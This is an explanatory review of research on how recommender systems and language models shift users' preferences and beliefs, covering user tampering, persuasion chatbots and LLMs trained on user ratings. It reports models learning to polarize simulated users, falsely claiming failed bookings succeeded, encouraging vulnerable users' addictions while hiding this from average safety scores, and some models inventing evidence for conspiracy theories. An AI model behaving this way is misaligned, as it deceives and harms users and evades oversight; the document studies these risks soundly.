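A social media recommender collects candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each one, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting a tweet, replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. The score is roughly a weighted sum:

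score = Σ w_k·p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability that the user engages in way k, and w_k is the weight the company gives to that kind of engagement. X, formerly Twitter, gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 27. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.127. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.31, so it ranks higher, even if most of the replies are angry.

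A system that ranks this way looks only one step ahead. To see why the time horizon matters, suppose a recommender serves one user for ten sessions and can show either neutral or provocative items. The user is less likely to click on provocative items at first, but acquires a taste for them after three sessions:

| Items shown | Clicks per session, sessions 1–3 | Clicks per session, sessions 4–10 | Total |
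|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Provocative | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

A one-step learner compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows neutral items every time, so it never gets data showing that the user's taste could shift. A learner that maximizes the total over ten sessions shows provocative items from the start, because it loses 0.3 clicks over the first three sessions but gains 1.4 over the other seven.

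The provocative plan pulls ahead in the fifth session. Many reinforcement-learning systems discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next click counts. In this example, the provocative plan has the higher discounted total when γ is above about 0.71.

The extra 1.1 clicks come entirely from a preference shift, even though the task is bounded.

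### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) formally defines this kind of influence. It starts from the usual setup, in which the state is a record of past recommendations and clicks, and the reward is engagement. But users with identical records can have different interests. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's interests, and recommendations can change that variable.

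User tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by changing this hidden variable. The system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. In the ten-session example, provocative items would then always earn 0.4, and the long-horizon learner would show neutral ones. Its actual choice differs, so it counts as user tampering.

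Researchers had already worked on a similar problem called *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why most of the fixes don't apply to recommender systems. Those fixes assume that the designers intended a fixed goal, and that the goal doesn't influence what the system observes next. A user's interests have no fixed correct value, because they change with what the user sees. Those interests also determine the user's clicks, which the recommender must observe in order to learn.

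Designers could in principle fix this by modeling the user's tastes at the start, then rewarding the system for the engagement that this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. But if the user later became interested in politics on their own, the system would still treat them as uninterested. The designers would need to distinguish natural changes from those the system induced, and nobody has a good general way to do that. Other proposals penalize preference shifts directly or use path-specific objectives, which don't reward the system for gains made by changing the user.

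Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation had five kinds of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other kinds. Whenever the system showed partisan users a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

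The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed left-wing posts to collect clicks. With right-wing users it followed the same plan with left and right swapped. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them posts that fitted their existing tastes. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user absent from its training.

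The tampering strategy earned only slightly more reward than a crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The crude policy also polarized users a little by accident, because some of its random posts came from the opposing side. Q-learning still produced the tampering strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A system can therefore learn to change its users even when a much less manipulative policy would do almost as well.

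However, the researchers built the opportunity into the simulated users, so the result shows what a learner does with it but not whether real users offer it. They also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy. Industrial systems, which use neural networks and choose from far more items, may not find such a plan.

### Incentives that one-step training was supposed to hide

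*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a recommender only on the next click can fail to keep it from learning to change its users. In the paper, *auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm's own output causes in the data it will see later, as when a recommender changes its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and a change in the training method can *reveal* it.

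They tested this with a very small game in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always gives more immediate reward, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should always defect. Cooperating is like showing the provocative items in the first three sessions, because both give up reward now to improve the agent's later situation.

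Ordinary one-step learners defected. *Population-based training* runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When it was added, many learners cooperated, even though each was still trained only on its immediate reward. Selection favored learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

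Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection. With γ set to 0, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent couldn't observe its previous move and usually repeated it. Most of its cooperation therefore followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and most of its defection followed defection, for a reward of −0.5. Q-learning credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting.

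Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. The difference appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so tests of less accurate recommenders may miss the problem.

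The researchers tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to another. It mostly worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

Companies also choose between recommender algorithms. Milli and colleagues note that platforms use A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, to find the ranking that best keeps people coming back. Suppose a company tests the neutral and provocative recommenders from the earlier example. After three sessions, the neutral one leads by 1.5 clicks to 1.2. After ten, the provocative one leads by 6.1 to 5.0, and the company adopts it. This can happen even if neither recommender plans ahead and no engineer knows why the provocative one got more clicks. The example is an analogy with the toy experiments, and there is no direct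 evidence that this has happened on a real platform. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem can also arise in any system trained on human feedback, which would include chatbots trained on user ratings.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to see what engagement ranking does in practice. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without seeing the two lists separately.

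The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the political tweets the algorithm selected, users felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

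When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the algorithm's, users rated them only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by users' answers to that question. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from users' political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same.

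Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2024 when they compared the professed values of 715 X users with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated weakly and negatively with users' values, at −0.15. One possible reason is that people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts, which get more replies. The researchers have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

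One-step ranking is enough to explain the results of both audits. A post that makes someone angry can get a reply today, so the algorithm can get replies without making that person angrier over time. The loop that Epstein and colleagues describe could occur even if the user's tastes stayed fixed and the system inferred them incorrectly. The audits also can't show lasting effects, since Milli and colleagues asked users how they felt right after each tweet.

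### Experiments on real feeds

A recommender can gain by changing its users' politics only if its feed changes their attitudes and the changed attitudes lead to more engagement. Experiments have mostly tested whether feeds change attitudes.

Two of the largest experiments took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to reduce posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's political leaning. The study covered 23,377 users, and the treatment lasted three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The treatment had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and *affective polarization* (hostility toward the other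 party). The results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

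Other researchers have since run experiments without the platforms' help:

| Experiment | Users, including controls | Length of treatment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder | None detected |
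| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and news; no change in polarization | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected | Engagement down 0.06 SD, not significant |
| Stray and colleagues: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Polarization down 0.027 SD | Daily minutes: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 |

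*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the feeds of X users during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Depending on the group, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed or added more of them. Participants who saw fewer of the posts felt warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, as one would expect if the posts caused the change. Both effects were small on a scale of 0 to 100, with confidence intervals that come close to zero. Participants also felt less angry while scrolling when they saw fewer of the posts and angrier when they saw more, but this had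 faded by the final survey.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Switching also made people more negative about Ukraine's president and more likely to rank issues such as immigration and crime as priorities. It didn't change their party loyalties or affective polarization.

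Switching the algorithm off had no such effects. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news outlets, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from those accounts. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no such effects in 2020, when most users had presumably spent years with ranked feeds. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

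The newest and longest of these trials, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to apply five alternative rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some rankings favored posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from reliable sources. Together they narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

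These results count against the mechanism in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where posts from the other side make people more partisan. The users in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw somewhat more content from the other side and did not become more polarized. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who subscribed to news from the other side became slightly less polarized. Feeds can change people's attitudes, but probably not the way the simulated recommender did.

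There is even less evidence that changed attitudes lead to more engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts in either direction, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Engagement rose when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on, but the algorithm picked posts with almost five times as many likes, which could explain the increase even if the users hadn't changed. In Stray and colleagues' trial, people spent slightly more time on X when outsiders rearranged its feed. X's own ranking was apparently not the best way to hold desktop users' attention, so it is even less likely to have come from a successful long-term plan to change them.

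### Influence without a learned strategy

None of these experiments shows that a recommender has learned to change its users. A system that ranks posts only by the next click would also shift attitudes if engaging posts happened to lean one way. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, proving exploitation would require comparing the real system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences, which nobody can do on a live platform. A company could check whether its system follows the pattern seen in the simulation, showing posts it predicts a user will ignore and getting more clicks from that user later. That check would require the system's predictions, which outside researchers don't have.

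The experiments' null results are also limited because they mostly concern politics, and political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. A recommender that learned to change people would have more to gain from changing their taste in videos or their habit of opening the app. Of these experiments, Gauthier and colleagues' came closest to measuring such a change, with data on whom people follow. The accounts a user follows affect what they see and click on for months, so a system with a long horizon could gain by influencing which ones they choose.

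Trials that change individual users' feeds also miss effects that spread through other users' behavior. If a platform rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and those posts also reach users in the control group. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a whole platform adopted them, but their trial can't test this.

### The European right to a feed without profiling

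The European Union has let users opt out of personalized ranking without waiting for proof that it manipulates them. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a recommender "not based on profiling, at least as an option" (EU Law Analysis, 2025). A chronological feed meets this requirement. Without a profile of the user, the system can't choose posts to suit that person's weaknesses, and it gains nothing by making the profile more predictable.

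The right has been hard to use. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the non-profiled feed and could not make it permanent. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on October 2, 2025. According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), Meta appealed, but in January 2026 it made the required design changes for users in the Netherlands. In March 2026, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organizations, filed a complaint that YouTube's non-profiled option was counterintuitive and hard to reach.

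The European Commission has concentrated on other parts of the Digital Services Act. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the deceptive design of the blue checkmark, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to how it manages the risks of its recommender, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission extended investigation into X regarding recommender systems risk management*. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complains that the Commission enforces the rules on systemic risks while leaving the right to a non-profiled feed "effectively dormant".

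Even an option that is easy to find may come too late for many users. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off, people kept following the accounts they already followed, and their political views stayed the same. The right probably helps new users most, because they could choose the chronological feed before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow. Most people stay with the ranked feed when it is the default. When the study began on X in 2023, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, and the rest were more likely to have a college degree and to use X for serious news.

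## Chatbots built to change beliefs

Researchers have built chatbots whose only task is to change a person's belief, unlike recommenders, which are rewarded for clicks and may change beliefs as a side effect. The chatbot gets a topic and a side to argue, talks with someone for about ten minutes, and is scored by how far that person's opinion moves.

### Measuring and training persuasion

In most of these experiments, a participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talks with the chatbot and then rates the statement again. Answers can drift for other reasons, so a control group has no persuasive conversation. The researchers then calculate

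effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

usually with an adjustment for each person's first rating. If the two groups end at 61 and 51, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or a fifth of the people may have moved 50. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the change lasted. It also helps to rule out that people were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

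*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of this kind. It covers 76,977 responses from British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

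A developer who has thousands of such conversations, each with a measured change in opinion, can train on them in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches a model to imitate successful conversations, and the researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive. The developer can also train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, given the conversation so far. The researchers trained GPT-4o to do this on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

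This is a stronger version of Cicero's value filter, which only discarded the worst messages. If the predictions followed a bell curve, the best of 12 replies would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average reply, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Each extra draft therefore helps less than the one before, and the gain depends mainly on how much the drafts differ.

The reward model made open-weight Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, while imitation made no detectable difference. The reward model raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to make small models more persuasive, in environments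 built from records of people persuading each other.

### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues also had a language model with web search check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate:

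| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, on Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the March GPT-4o; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times the computing power, same later training | +1.8 | Higher |
| Imitation of successful conversations, on Llama models | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

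Personalizing the chatbots' arguments using a person's age, politics or reasons for their view, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points. Two techniques that human persuaders use, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The number of factual claims explains much of this. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced. With the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of under 6. Of those claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16%. These chatbots shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had started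 out opposed.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people. A large Llama model told to make up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. More persuasive models aren't always less accurate either, since larger models were better on both measures when their later training was the same. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that the score rewards claims whether or not they are true, and a model that has to produce 22 claims in nine minutes will probably run out of accurate ones.

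### Elections and conspiracy theories

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots on voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and voters in Canada and Poland who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The American effect may be smaller because most voters there already had firm opinions of the candidates.

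These chatbots also relied on facts and evidence, but in all three countries those arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. A commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025) attributes this to imbalances in what the models "know", and notes that it happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

The same method can move people toward the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

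Later work supports the result. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended it to antisemitic theories, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended it to theories about current events. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review that found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

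Chatbots can be persuasive even when the facts are against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version did about as well in both directions. Very large changes were more common with arguments against the theories, which moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor.

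Adding an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the decrease at 11.0. Part of the reason is that the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against it instead. Four newer models were given explicit permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started, so the damage was reversible, at least when the correction came immediately.

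### Contests with human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) compared models with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested AI against stronger human persuaders, including the best performers from an online tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

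| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive.

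The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's lead might be smaller in speech, which is slower to deliver than text, though the study didn't test this.

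Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

Chatbots can also change what people do. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that 61% of people in a shopping experiment chose a sponsored book after a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22% in the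 least effective condition.

The petition study also found that the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Prompting a chatbot to use information about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and building up from small commitments, raised signing by 23.7 points. The differences between strategies were modest, but a developer who trains a chatbot to get signatures or sales would have less reason to favor evidence than one who trains it to change opinions.

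### Outside the paid survey

Nearly all of these participants were paid to discuss the topic, whereas ordinary users can ignore or close a chatbot. A team at the University of Zurich tried to study persuasion in a natural setting. From November 2024 to March 2025, it posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. There was no comparison group, so this rate doesn't show that AI comments worked better than human ones.

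The researchers did not tell the forum's users or moderators until the experiment was over. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission. They also listed comments in which the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers did review the comments before posting them, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning.

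People on the forum had agreed to have their opinions challenged, but not to take part in an experiment. Inventing a trauma also gives readers false evidence, because they give weight to personal experience.

Velez and colleagues found a more acceptable way to study ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters who knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information. For eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations.

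The hidden persuader had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and 40% of participants never saw the subject mentioned. This only partly explains the weak result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068. A typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it.

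This is the best evidence that survey experiments overstate what a chatbot can do to people who use it for other things. It doesn't show how far a determined company could shift users' beliefs, because the chatbot followed a deliberately cautious instruction and had not been trained to persuade. A system trained on its users' opinions over many weeks might learn to create the opportunities to persuade that this one waited for, as the simulated recommender learned to prepare its users before collecting clicks.

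### When evidence becomes manipulation

Another objection is that giving people evidence is not manipulation, however well it works. The experiments partly support this. Chatbots persuaded people mostly with facts, while personalization and psychological techniques added little or made the chatbots less persuasive. Someone who drops a conspiracy theory because a chatbot answered their evidence with true statements has used their judgment.

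But people need reliable information to judge well, and they can't check what they read in a fast conversation. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. It isn't clear why the number of claims matters so much. More claims may add up to a better case, or make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. People may also assume that a long list makes a strong case without weighing the claims in it, and a system that relies on that habit is exploiting their judgment.

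Checking each claim would not be enough either. Even when told to be truthful, GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Most of the information it used to promote the theories was accurate. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Rewarding a chatbot for moving someone to one side gives it no incentive to provide that information.

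Conversations that weaken conspiracy theories and conversations that spread them have the same objective, to change belief, but in opposite directions. Because the score measures neither truth nor balance, whether such a chatbot informs or manipulates people depends on which side it has to argue and what limits its developers add.

### How laboratories classify persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 15, 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion and lists three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of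 misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The low rate of political conversations somewhat supports that view. But a company's usage rules don't cover an open-weight model on someone's own computer, and a reward model was enough to make a small open-weight model as persuasive as GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues built that reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that OpenAI's new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models.

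## Language models trained on users' and audiences' reactions

Unlike persuasive chatbots, which are built to change people's minds, most language models are built for other tasks, such as answering questions, booking flights or writing advertisements. Their developers may still train them on how people react. Reactions such as thumbs-ups and clicks are free to collect and come from the people the product is for, but training on them rewards any output that gets a good reaction, including a lie the user doesn't notice.

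### Four tasks with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, and trained it on four tasks:

| Task | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
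| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky, and enjoys it if they do | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user's question gives away their own opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

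Language models also played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the top ones more likely and replies like the bottom ones less likely. The method suits real ratings because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. The retrained chatbot then talked to new users, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

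The harmful behaviors appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. None required a long-term plan, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

The booking task suggests that chatbots turn to influencing users when they can't earn good ratings by doing the task or admitting failure. If the tool had worked, the chatbot could have earned a good rating by booking the flight. But the tool failed, and users gave low ratings to chatbots that admitted it, so the chatbot could get a high rating only by affecting what the user believed or wanted. The lie about the booking is deception in the sense used here, because the user's false belief earns the rating.

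### When only a few users can be gamed

Many people who ask for help with an addiction would rate honest advice above encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy task so that only 2% of users were *gameable*, meaning they rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage those users' habits and gave everyone else proper advice.

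Suppose a gameable user gives encouragement a 9 and sound advice a 4, while other users give them 3 and 8. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

| Chatbot's behavior | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting is the best available policy, but it gains 0.1 points, so a developer who watched the average rating would see only a slight improvement.

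The problem is also hard to see in average safety scores. If 2% of users are gameable, and the chatbot gives harmful replies to 90% of them and to nobody else, its overall rate is 1.8%. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 40% chance of finding no harmful reply, yet among a million users, 18,000 would get one. A public benchmark may reveal even less than a random sample, because its questions don't contain the cues that set off the behavior. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

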